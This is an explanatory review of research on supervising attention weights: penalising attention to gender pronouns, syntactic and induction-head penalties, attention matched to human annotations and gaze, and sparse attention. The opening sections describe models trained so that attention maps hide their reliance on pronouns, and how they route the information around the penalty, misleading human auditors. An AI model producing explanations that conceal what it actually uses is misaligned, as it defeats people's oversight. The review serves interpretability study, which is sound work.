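The experimenters needed tasks in which the words chosen for the attention penalty were clearly useful. In the clearest one, they labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female according to the pronouns in the text, so a model that uses the pronouns can get every biography right. They also trained models on copies with the pronouns anonymised, to measure how accurate they could be using only the other words. They used a model that attends directly to word embeddings, a BiLSTM with attention, and BERT.

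| Model | Accuracy without pronouns in the text | Accuracy, no penalty | Attention on pronouns, no penalty | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Attention on pronouns, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 66.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
| BERT, average over heads | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| BERT, maximum over heads | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% | under 0.0001% |

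A penalty on attention to pronouns lowered BERT's average attention on them from 80.8% to under 0.001%, but its accuracy stayed at 99.9%. Without pronouns in the text, BERT reached only 72.8%. The penalised model must therefore have relied on the pronouns for much of its accuracy, although almost none of its attention was on them.

Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, repeated the experiment with five random seeds. BERT's average attention on pronouns fell from 55.1% to 0.0003%, and accuracy was again 99.9%. With the pronouns removed, accuracy fell to 82.3%, which is nearly ten points higher than in the original study. The other words evidently contain more clues to gender than the first result suggested, but accuracy is still more than 17 points lower without pronouns.

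The way Pruthi and colleagues selected their models favours this outcome. They saved the model after each pass through the training data, then chose the version with the lowest attention on the impermissible words among those within 2% of the original accuracy. The results show what a determined practitioner can obtain, and the average training run may reduce attention less or lose more accuracy.

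The penalty did remove reliance in one task, but it also lowered accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues joined each film-review sentence to an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia and penalised attention to the whole review. The embedding model's accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, which is no better than guessing. The BiLSTM fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, while BERT stayed above 90%. Pruthi and colleagues suspected that the two weaker models had too few parameters. Habacker and colleagues tested this by making the embeddings up to four times as large, but accuracy still dropped. They suggest that the penalty missed some informative words in other tasks but covered all of them in this one.

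### How the models kept the information

The models with unchanged accuracy bypassed the penalty in several ways. Pruthi and colleagues identified two of them by setting the attention weights on pronouns to exactly zero in trained models. The BiLSTM still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had moved the pronouns' information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer.

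The embedding model cannot move information between words before attention. When the experimenters set the same weights to zero, its accuracy fell to about 50%, so it had depended on pronouns through weights that added up to less than 1%. That accuracy was also below the 66.8% of a model trained without pronouns, which suggests that the embedding model had learned to use little else.

The embedding model could make use of such small weights because the pronoun vectors grew longer during training and so offset them. The following lengths are invented to show the effect:

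| Attention on the pronoun | Length of its vector | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.992 | 1 | 0.992 |
| 0.008 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 0.008 | 10 | 0.080 |
| 0.008 | 124 | 0.992 |

A vector 124 times as long would fully restore the original contribution, but a much shorter one can be enough to produce the right answer. If the other words have a combined weight of 0.992 and an average push of 0.05 towards the wrong answer, they contribute about 0.05 in total. A pronoun vector of length 10 contributes 0.08 towards the right answer, which outweighs them.

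A word's embedding can also be long while its attention weight stays low, because the attention score in this model is the dot product of the embedding with a learned query vector. Extending the embedding at right angles to the query doesn't change the score, but the classifier can still use the added length.

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖, instead of the weight alone. This would detect the growth in the embedding model but not the BiLSTM's bypass, because it would credit a neighbouring position with content that came from the pronoun. Pruthi and colleagues saw no growth in the BiLSTM's embeddings, which is consistent with the BiLSTM having an easier route.

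BERT needs a separate explanation because the experimenters blocked attention between the pronouns and the other words in every layer, so neighbouring words couldn't pick up the information. Only a special classification position at the start of the text, whose final vector determines the prediction, could attend to both groups. But Habacker and colleagues learned from the original team that the penalty covered this position's attention only in the last of the 12 layers.

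The first 11 layers could therefore carry the pronoun's information to the classification position. It could then stay in the residual stream, so the last layer wouldn't have to attend to the pronoun again. Neither team tested this route directly, but it is much more likely than longer vectors making up for the smaller weights. To contribute as much through a weight of 0.00001 as through one of 0.808, a vector would have to be about 80,000 times as long, and layer normalization limits such growth. The BERT result thus shows that penalizing attention in one layer does little to stop BERT from using the pronoun, but not that BERT could still use it if all 12 layers were penalized.

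Pruthi and colleagues also trained recurrent models to transform sequences, for instance by reversing them. The correct attention pattern for these tasks is known because each output token comes from one input token. In the reversal task, the penalty lowered attention on the correct tokens from 94.1% to 0.01%, but accuracy was still 99.8%. Accuracy was 88.1% for models with uniform attention and 84.1% for models with no attention.

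Models that differed only in their random seed learned different solutions. Some attended one or two positions away from the correct token, where the recurrent encoder had presumably left a copy. Others put all their attention on the first hidden state. In a task that swapped neighbouring tokens, a milder penalty of λ = 0.1 left an average of 24.4% of attention on the correct tokens. The standard deviation across five seeds was 22.6 percentage points, according to figures Habacker and colleagues obtained from the original team. A designer who blocks the bypass in one training run can't assume the next run will use the same one.

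After the experimenters switched attention off, a few models that had put all their attention on the first state still beat the models without attention. Attention had apparently helped these models learn, although they no longer needed it to produce their output.

### What people concluded from the attention maps

The human study by Pruthi and colleagues used BiLSTMs that classified people as physicians or surgeons from short biographies. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers strengthened the link between gender and profession by removing 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians. The models reached about 96% accuracy, or roughly 93% when the pronouns were anonymised.

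Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from each of three models, with words highlighted according to attention. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of predictions from the model with ordinary attention. The figure was 0% for both the penalised model and a model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss, which pushes attention away from an original model's pattern.

The drop to zero is unsurprising, since the students no longer saw words such as "Ms." highlighted. Their ratings of how well the highlighted words captured the factors behind the predictions are more informative. On a scale from 1 to 4, they gave ordinary attention 3.00, the penalised model 2.67, and the model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss 1.00. The last model scored lowest because it usually put all its attention on one uninformative word. The penalised model still highlighted words relevant to the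 occupation, such as "medicine", so its explanation looked credible.

Habacker and colleagues did not repeat this part because they considered the sample too small to be useful. Three students are too few to establish how often auditors would be misled, but the original study shows that a model can rely on gender and still produce an attention map that informed readers find fairly convincing.

### Models trained without such a penalty

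Before the penalty, all three architectures put most of their attention on the pronouns, which decided the label, so their attention maps were roughly right. Training on the task loss alone had not separated where the models attended from what they used. Adding the penalty did, and this made the maps wrong. These results don't show that ordinary attention maps are usually misleading, but they do show that an auditor needs to know the training loss before treating an attention map as evidence.

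Some of the same bypasses also arise in ordinary training. The models Serrano and Smith studied had no penalty on attention, yet their recurrent encoders spread information across many positions. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) studied tasks in which only a small segment of the input determines the answer. They found that ordinary training can produce accurate models whose attention fails to identify that segment.

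Later research has narrowed the dispute without settling it. Bibal and colleagues report that whether attention weights explain a model's predictions seems to depend on the task. Changing the weights often matters little when a model classifies a single text, but does much more damage in translation or in tasks that compare two texts. Their survey also covers evidence that some transformer heads track grammatical relations, though this describes a model's general behavior and doesn't explain a particular prediction.

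The survey also weakens the one result that both sides of the original debate accepted, the low correlation between attention and gradients. When researchers compared several established explanation methods, including gradient-based ones, the methods agreed only slightly with one another, so the low correlation may reflect a fault in either attention or gradients. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

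Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) partly defended attention in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They estimated how much information each hidden state contained about the model's output. In BiLSTMs with additive attention, which scores each state with a small neural network, the most attended states tended to be the most informative, even when the models were trained to attend differently. This tendency was weaker with scaled dot-product attention, the kind that transformers use. A hidden state can also be informative because of words elsewhere in the text, so the finding doesn't justify highlighting the word at that state's position.

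Other researchers have tried to make attention weights better explanations. One approach trains each hidden state to stay closer to its own word. Another separates a transformer's attention weights into a part that affects the output and a part that cancels out. In the earlier example, where the contributions were 1, 2 and 3, moving from (0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.5) changes the weights by (0.5, −1, 0.5), which adds nothing to the sum. Removing such components leaves what Bibal and colleagues call "effective attention". This removes the part that cancels out within a single layer, but it can't show information that earlier layers have already moved.

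Current work on transformers mostly treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends following them up with ablations, since the maps alone show only correlations. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example from a language model told not to use a particular word. Under high pressure to produce the word, the model's attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when it failed to comply and 0.012 when it complied. Its attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases, so these averages did not indicate whether the model would follow the instruction.

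## Rewarding attention on the tokens a person would choose

Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to words that their models needed, but designers who supervise attention usually reward attention to the words or image regions that a person would consider relevant. They hope that the model will then base its answers on them. The target pattern can come from a theory, such as a grammar, or from people's annotations and eye movements.

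### Attention between grammatically related words

A dependency grammar describes a sentence as a tree in which each word except the root modifies one other word, its parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests", and "nests" depends on "builds". BERT develops heads that specialise in such relations, although its training does not explicitly reward them. One head may attend between adjectives and nouns, and another between verbs and their objects. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this specialisation *syntactic attention structure*. To measure it, they guess each word's parent from the strongest attention link in either direction, using the best head for each type of relation. The share of correct guesses is the attachment score.

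The structure appears abruptly in ordinary training. BERT's loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the attachment score jumped at the start of this fall. Accuracy on BLiMP jumped soon afterwards. BLiMP tests grammar with pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", and a model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

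This order of events suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention structure, but both could have a common cause. Among 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those with higher attachment scores were no better at grammar or at predicting text, which is a reason to doubt that dependence.

Chen and colleagues therefore changed the structure during training. For two words i and j, they took the largest attention weight in each direction over all heads and layers:

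γ(i, j) = max aᵢⱼ + max aⱼᵢ

They then trained BERT on the loss

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(i, j)

where the sum covers all pairs of words in a dependency relation, and L_MLM is BERT's usual loss for predicting hidden words. A negative λ promotes the structure, and a positive λ suppresses it.

A single head can make the maximum high. If one head in BERT-base gives a weight of 0.9 from "nests" to "ugly" and the other 143 give 0.01, the maximum is 0.9, the same as if all 144 heads gave 0.9. When λ is negative, a network can therefore get the reward with a few syntactic heads whose outputs it barely uses, while relying on the other heads for its predictions. Suppressing attention restricts the network much more, because the maximum is low only if every head gives the pair a low weight. Even then, information about "ugly" can reach "nests" through a third word.

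The table gives averages over three random seeds. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Lower loss is better, and higher scores are better on the two benchmarks.

| Model | Loss, 100K steps | GLUE, 100K | BLiMP, 100K | Loss, 300K steps | GLUE, 300K | BLiMP, 300K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
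| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

At 100,000 steps, promoting the structure had not improved grammar and had made the model much worse at everything else, while suppressing it had lowered the grammar score by 7 points. By 300,000 steps, the suppressed model had almost caught up on GLUE, but its grammar score was 13 points below the baseline. This makes it more likely that the structure matters for grammar in particular. The promoted model's BLiMP score of 0.77 is not clear evidence of a benefit, since the baseline's standard error is 0.05.

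Chen and colleagues think promoting the structure hurt the model because two ways of predicting words compete. When they suppressed the structure, the loss began to fall earlier, at about 6,000 steps, and the model became better at using long stretches of context. They infer that syntactic attention is a simple strategy that can crowd out this alternative. Suppressing it for only 3,000 steps gave the model a small advantage at 100,000 steps, which disappeared with longer training. Models did worst when they stopped the suppression in the middle of the early fall in loss, and after longer suppression the usual jump in the attachment score never happened.

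Promotion can work better in other settings. *Tree-Planted Transformers* (Yoshida, Someya and Oseki, 2024) trained left-to-right language models to reflect syntactic trees in their attention weights. These models significantly outperformed ordinary transformers on SyntaxGym, another test of grammar. So Chen and colleagues' reward may have failed to improve BERT's grammar because of its form or strength. But a better SyntaxGym score doesn't show that the finished model relies on the tree-like attention, because the training could also have improved its other components.

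### Needed for learning or needed at test time

An ablation can show that a finished network needs a component at test time, while suppressing the component during training shows whether a network can acquire an ability without it. Chen and colleagues point out that the two methods can give different results. Attention heads could help a network learn grammar early on and then become vestigial, yet removing them might still do damage because later layers had adapted to their output. A finished network may also depend on a head that it could have done without if that head had been suppressed from the start of training.

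Their own experiment is about learning. They conclude that some grammatical abilities depend on syntactic attention, but that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of them. They also accept that the relevant structure may be something closely associated with syntactic attention. They are right to be cautious, because the penalty lowers all direct attention between related words, whether or not a specialised head provides it. Penalising the same number of unrelated pairs at the same distances would help show how much of the damage comes from losing syntax and how much from losing access to nearby words.

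A distinctive attention pattern may also have no useful function. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) reports training small BERT models on datasets of different sizes and finding that syntactic heads emerge sharply once there is enough data. The paper also analyses a simplified attention model mathematically. With little data and weak regularisation, that model's heads first diverged by fitting random features of the training examples, which did not help on new ones.

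Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied both kinds of test to how well language models predict human reading times. People read a word more slowly when it is less predictable, so a model's probabilities can help predict how long they take. The fit improves early in training but usually levels off or gets worse later, even as the model becomes better at predicting text. Aoyama and Wilcox noticed that the best fit tended to coincide with the emergence of syntactic heads and of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

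They first switched off heads one at a time in partly trained models. If the specialised heads caused the decline, removing them should have improved the fit more than removing other heads. Across five models, five checkpoints, four reading datasets and two measures of specialisation, no correlation remained significant after correcting for multiple testing. Self-repair may have hidden some effects, but the signs of the correlations also differed between model families.

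Suppression during training had a clearer effect. Aoyama and Wilcox trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a version of the syntactic penalty. This lowered the models' grammar scores, as expected, and tended to improve their fit to human reading times by the end of training. A penalty on induction heads gave mixed results and worsened the fit on one dataset at both strengths they tried. Neither penalty always fully prevented the decline in fit.

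Models with less attention to grammatical relations matched human reading better, even though such attention looks humanlike. This is some evidence against the idea that a humanlike internal structure will make a model behave more like a person. However, the models are very small, and the penalties may have changed more than the targeted heads.

### Induction heads without the induction pattern

Suppressing a pattern tests whether a model needs an ability only if that ability can't survive in another form. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) found that copying can survive in another form. They wanted to know whether language models need induction heads to learn other tasks from examples in their input. They first tried a structural penalty on the *prefix-matching score*. For a random sequence that appears twice, this score is the average attention from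 each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy.

When they computed the penalty on separate random sequences, the model avoided the pattern there but kept both the pattern and the ability to copy in ordinary text. Computing it on the training text lowered the score everywhere, yet the model still learned to repeat random sequences, with its attention moved one position later. If the text contains "A B C" and later another "A", an ordinary induction head at the second "A" attends to "B". The penalised model could instead attend to "C" and read the identity of "B" there, presumably because a head in an earlier layer had copied it from the previous position. Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent models had avoided their penalty in a similar way.

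The failure with random sequences is relevant to Aoyama and Wilcox's mixed results, since they also applied their induction penalty to synthetic repetitions. The penalty reduced their models' use of earlier context, but the models may still have done some copying in natural text.

Şahin and colleagues had more success by removing the incentive to copy. They left out of the task loss every token that the model could predict by copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair, or 31.7% of the training tokens. After 5,000 steps, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random gave 93.5%, so the reduction in training data didn't cause the difference. By the end of training, the model matched or beat the ordinary one on many tasks that require an answer not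 found in the input. Over 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5% against the ordinary model's 20.6%, and 22.1% against 15.1% when the examples excluded the correct answer.

Some heads in the new model still attended in the induction pattern, but many of them lowered the probability of the correct token. This was true of six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, compared with two in the ordinary model. From their attention maps alone, these heads would look like copying heads, even though they work against copying.

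Training that promotes induction heads can likewise produce the expected pattern without making the model depend on it much. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training text. This reliably increased induction activity but did not consistently improve performance on tasks with examples in the input. When they removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, the models trained only on natural text had the largest relative drop in performance. The added sequences seem to have spread copying over more heads, so that each one mattered less.

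### Training attention to match human annotations

When people supply the target, the penalty usually compares two distributions. Let tⱼ be the share of attention that the annotation assigns to position j, and aⱼ the model's attention weight there. Two common choices are cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

R_CE = −Σⱼ tⱼ log aⱼ

R_KL = Σⱼ tⱼ log(tⱼ / aⱼ)

For a fixed target, cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient. Both are lowest when the model's attention equals the target. If the target is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and the model attends equally to all four positions, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls to zero when the model splits its attention equally between the first two. Neither formula includes the value vectors, so either penalty can be at its minimum while the head passes on little or nothing.

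Word alignments were among the first targets for training attention. An alignment links each word of a translation to the source words it translates. Researchers had often treated a translation model's attention as an alignment, but *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) shows a German–English model whose attention did not match the expected links. The paper therefore suggests supervising attention with alignments from a separate program.

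These links first have to be converted into a distribution. When a translated word aligns with several source words, *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention* (2016) splits the desired attention equally among them. It gives a word with no link the link of its nearest aligned neighbour, with preference for the one on the right. *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation* (Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah, 2016) added the distance between attention and alignments to the loss of a Chinese–English system, which significantly improved both its translations and its alignments. The supervision helped, but the translations could also have improved because the model learned better word representations during training.

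*Rationales* are the words people give as reasons for a label. For natural language inference, *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) marks a word as relevant if annotators highlighted it or used it in a written explanation. The model receives these marks only during training.

Such marks can be a poor guide to what a model needs. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) trained BiLSTM classifiers on three datasets with human highlights. Supervision made the attention maps more like the highlights in all three. Classification stayed about as good in two but got worse on e-SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the annotation instructions, which led people to leave out words that appeared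 in both sentences. To decide whether "Two children are on a rug" follows from a longer sentence, a model needs to check that the longer sentence mentions children and a rug, but a person may take such matches for granted and highlight something else.

They also found that additional layers of context made plausible attention harder to obtain, and their early experiments with BERT suggested that any single head or layer was unlikely to provide it. Mixing of information between positions would explain both findings.

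*Eye movements* can supply targets without people having to explain their choices. Several recent projects record where people look while they control a robot or watch its camera. They then train a robot policy, the network that chooses the robot's actions, with a penalty for attending to different places. The penalty moves the policy's attention toward where people look. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the ten image patches that the model attended to most contained 19% of the human gaze before the penalty and 51% after it.

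However, too strong a penalty can hurt performance. In *GazeAct* (2026), a penalty weight of λ = 0.001 improved performance on every robot task, while λ = 10 made it worse. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) also found that following gaze less strictly helped. It used a second model to turn gaze into written reasoning steps for training. Overall accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher when that model could add regions and ignore some of the places people had looked than when it could only select from those places. People look at things for many reasons, so a model that has to reproduce every glance may have to attend to irrelevant parts of the image.

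### A loss for attention to image regions

*Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2025) reports some of the largest gains from supervised attention. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki studied vision-language models, which turn an image into a grid of tokens and process them together with text. These models often fail at simple visual tasks, such as counting how many times two lines cross. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki thought that ordinary next-token training gives too weak a signal about where to look.

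Their penalty works in four steps:

1. Mark the image patches that matter, such as the points where the lines cross, and smooth the marks into a target distribution P.
2. In each layer, take every head's attention from the last answer token to the image tokens, and rescale it to sum to 1.
3. Average these distributions over the heads to get Q.
4. Compute the KL divergence from P to Q, average it over all layers, and add it to the usual loss with λ = 1.

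The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL.

| Task | Original model | Fine-tuned without attention loss | Fine-tuned with attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count line crossings | 47.62% | 62.64% | 70.23% |
| Decide whether a line connects two points | 49.62% | 53.82% | 62.21% |
| Locate a red square in a grid | 6.12% | 28.57% | 44.90% |
| Locate an object in a photograph | 16.79% | 26.28% | 35.77% |
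| Find a described object (RefCOCO validation set) | 90.05% | 90.65% | 91.45% |

The attention loss helped on all five tasks, and it also helped an older model, LLaVA-v1.5, on the four tasks the researchers tried. Some of the test sets are small. The line-crossing dataset has 1,200 images, with 240 for testing, so the gain of 7.6 points amounts to about 18 images. But gains of similar size on several tasks are unlikely to be chance, and they carried over when the researchers trained on one of the two location tasks and tested on the other.

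Esmaeilkhani and Latecki conclude that better attention to the relevant regions causes the improvement. The higher accuracy doesn't establish this, for several reasons.

The rescaling in the second step removes information about how much total attention the image receives. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report in *Supplementary Material for Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* that the last answer token gives only 2.33% of its attention to the image in the original Qwen model, and 10.93% in LLaVA. If Qwen kept this share and placed 80% of it on the right patches, those patches would receive less than 2% of all attention. The penalty would still be low, and the heat map would look excellent because it shows only the image. The low share doesn't settle whether the model uses those patches, since the pronoun experiments showed that a small weight can still matter if the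 vectors it multiplies are long.

Perfect attention to the crossings may also not be enough for the model to count them. The target distribution sums to 1 however many crossings there are, so each crossing would get about half of it if there were two and about a quarter if there were four. If every crossing patch held the same vector v, a head with perfect attention would output v in both cases. The model must therefore get the number from something else, such as differences between the vectors or information that earlier layers have combined.

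The marked patches are also extra training data. To put attention on the crossings, the model has to detect them, and the penalty trains all of its layers to do so. Once the model represents crossings well, another head or an earlier layer could pass the information to the answer. Two results are compatible with this explanation. Adding the attention loss lengthened the vectors at the crossing patches from 0.96 to 1.06 times their original length in Qwen and from 1.05 to 1.19 times in LLaVA. Supervising only the last layer gave 65.43% on line crossings, compared with 70.23% for all layers, which suggests that the effect on earlier processing is important.

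Finally, any additional loss can act as a regulariser, making the model fit its training data less closely. This can improve accuracy on new data even if the target map is meaningless. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki compared training with their penalty to training with no attention loss, but not to training with the same penalty on the wrong patches.

### What happens with the wrong regions

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) made the same comparison for an earlier group of methods. Visual question answering (VQA) models often answer from the question alone. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals this problem because its common answers differ between training and test.

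Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised test accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. They use human annotations of the relevant image regions to train the model's *sensitivity* rather than its attention weights. Sensitivity measures how strongly the probability of an answer responds to a small change in a region's features. A sensitivity target should be harder to meet without using the region than an attention target, because sensitivity depends on the whole path from the region to the output.

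Shrestha and colleagues trained the same models with three kinds of wrong cue. The first kind, irrelevant cues, inverted the human importance scores, so that the least relevant regions became the most important. The second used random scores that stayed fixed, and the third used random scores that changed on every pass through the data.

| Cues during training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
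|---|---|---|
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Fixed random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Changing random regions | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The baseline model without cues scored 40.1%. HINT gained 8.1 points with the right regions and 7.9 with the wrong ones, so the content of the annotations added 0.2 points. SCR scored slightly higher with the wrong regions. None of the differences between cues was statistically significant, and models trained with different cues got the same questions right or wrong about 90% of the time or more.

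Shrestha and colleagues think the methods work by making the model rely less on patterns it learned from the training data. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. On VQAv2, a dataset where the common answers are the same in training and validation, both methods lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test their explanation, they replaced the cues with a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether it is right or wrong. The penalty, applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, raised test accuracy to 48.9% without using any information about image regions.

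With relevant cues, the region a model was most sensitive to was more often one that people had marked, which was the aim of the supervision. But this was true of only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's. The shift in sensitivity accounted for almost none of the gain in accuracy.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) objects that such evaluations give these methods little chance to succeed. For many test questions, the model's input features don't contain the relevant object, so correct grounding could not help. The training cues are often wrong too. In GQA, another VQA dataset, matching objects by location marks an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching them by meaning marks 2.6, so more than half of the objects marked by location are irrelevant. Better data might well show a benefit from the right regions, but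 it would not change the explanation of the original gains, which also appeared with random regions.

Correct cues have since passed this kind of test. *GazeAct* compared real human gaze with simulated gaze, attention to the centre of the image, and attention to visually striking areas. The substitutes helped on some tasks, but real gaze gave the highest success rate on every task, so the benefit depended at least partly on where people had looked. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* also includes a comparison with gaze records shuffled between examples. Shuffling preserves the general habits of human gaze, such as a preference for the centre, and removes only the connection between each record and its image.

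### Changing the map after training

A comparison with wrong maps shows whether the content of the annotations matters during training, but not whether the finished model uses the supervised attention, because the right map could have served only as extra training data. Testing this requires intervening on the trained model. In the line-crossing task, an experimenter could block attention from the answer token to one of three crossings and check whether the answer changes from three to two. Blocking attention to an unrelated patch should leave the answer at three.

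*Attention in Reasoning* (2022) comes close to such a test. When the researchers replaced the attention in a visual-reasoning model with random attention, accuracy fell by 7.39 points. That alone is weak evidence, since any wrong pattern can lower accuracy. But accuracy also rose by 8.00 points when they inserted the correct attention, which general damage can't explain. The model's answers must therefore have depended on its attention in roughly the expected way.

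*Gaze Prompts* (2026) shows how much the evidence can differ between two uses of the same gaze data. One robot policy learned from an attention loss. Another received camera images with a crosshair where a person would look, both in training and in use. Removing the crosshair from the trained policy's images lowered its success rate from 72% to 58% over 50 attempts, close to the 60% of the policy with the attention loss. The drop is only seven attempts, but it is at least a direct measure of how much the policy relied on the crosshair.

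The policy with the attention loss has no crosshair to remove, so the researchers examined its attention by keeping the scene the same and changing which bowl the instruction named. The attention map changed more than an ordinary policy's did (a divergence of 0.068 compared with 0.047). This shows that the instruction influences where the policy attends. To test whether attention influences what the robot does, an experimenter would have to keep the instruction the same, move the attention to the other bowl, and see which bowl the robot picks up.

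## Sparse attention

A designer who trains for sparse attention specifies only that each position should read from few others, and training determines which ones. Rewarding attention on the right tokens, by contrast, requires knowing which tokens those are. A pattern with few connections is easier to read, and if the missing connections carry no information, it also rules out many explanations of the output. How many it rules out depends on whether the missing connections have weights that are exactly zero or only small.

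### Small weights and closed gates

Softmax turns a score zⱼ for each position into a weight:

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Softmax gives some weight to every position a head can read, because an exponential is never zero. A penalty can shrink this weight, but the head multiplies the weight by a vector, which can grow to compensate. Pruthi and colleagues' simplest model got all the information it needed about pronouns through less than 1% of its attention.

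Small weights also add up. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, prove that if all scores lie between −σ and σ, the largest weight among T positions cannot exceed

1 / (1 + (T − 1) exp(−2σ))

With σ = 3 and 404 positions, the limit on one position's attention weight is 0.5. The other 403 positions share at least half of the attention, about 0.0012 each. They would look blank on a heat map.

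A *hard gate* multiplies each weight by either 0 or 1. If the gate is 0, a longer vector can't compensate, because the product is still zero.

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, explain why this matters when reading a network's structure from its attention. They trained transformers to predict how objects move, and wanted the attention to show which objects affect which. Suppose only one object affects a ball. A softmax model can predict the ball's motion as long as it gives that object some weight, but it can give irrelevant objects more. Keeping only the weights above a threshold may then keep the wrong connections. They therefore added gates and a penalty on open connections, so that training favors keeping only the connections the model needs to predict well.

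In a simulated physics game, the gated model's connections differed from the true ones by 1.17 additions or deletions on average. An ordinary transformer's differed by 6.29, even though the researchers used the true connections to pick its best threshold. When they removed objects that had no effect on the one being predicted, the ordinary transformer's prediction error changed by 138% on average, and the gated model's changed much less. The ordinary transformer had therefore learned to rely on these irrelevant objects.

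### Sparse attention over mixed vectors

Like gates, sparsemax can produce exact zeros. It is a replacement for softmax that returns the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that are closest to the raw scores. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers with sparsemax to test whether sparse attention would identify a small set of influential words. It did not, because the attention layer weights internal vectors that already mix information from many words. They measured this mixing by calculating how strongly each word affected each internal vector. They summarised these influences with an entropy score, which is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if all words have equal influence. For a BiLSTM on IMDb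 film reviews, the score was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax.

They also compared the attention weights with two gradient-based rankings, one of the internal vectors and one of the words. The table gives the average rank correlations on IMDb.

| Model | Attention and important internal vectors | Attention and important words |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.98 | 0.31 |
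| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.92 | 0.44 |

Sparse attention indicated very well which internal vectors affected the output, but indicated less well which words did. Part of the BiLSTM's improvement in the first column is automatic, because a vector with zero weight can't affect the output, so the two rankings must agree about it.

The decline in the second column is not universal. On single sentences from film reviews, sparsemax raised the BiLSTM's correlation with important words from 0.25 to 0.45. Meister and colleagues also conclude that sparser attention spreads influence over more words, but the correlations they report have the wrong sign to support this. On IMDb, the correlation between the BiLSTM's sparsity setting and the entropy of word influence was −0.935, which would mean influence became more concentrated. The results do support their more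 cautious conclusion that nobody should assume, without specific evidence, that sparse attention is more interpretable.

Meister and colleagues also repeated the experiments in which Jain and Wallace, and Wiegreffe and Pinter, forced attention away from its original pattern. When they changed a BiLSTM's attention but kept all its other weights fixed, its accuracy on IMDb fell from 90% to 76%. A new network trained to have attention equally different from the original still reached 90%. They infer that the new network had moved information among its internal vectors, and they suspect that sparse attention has a similar effect.

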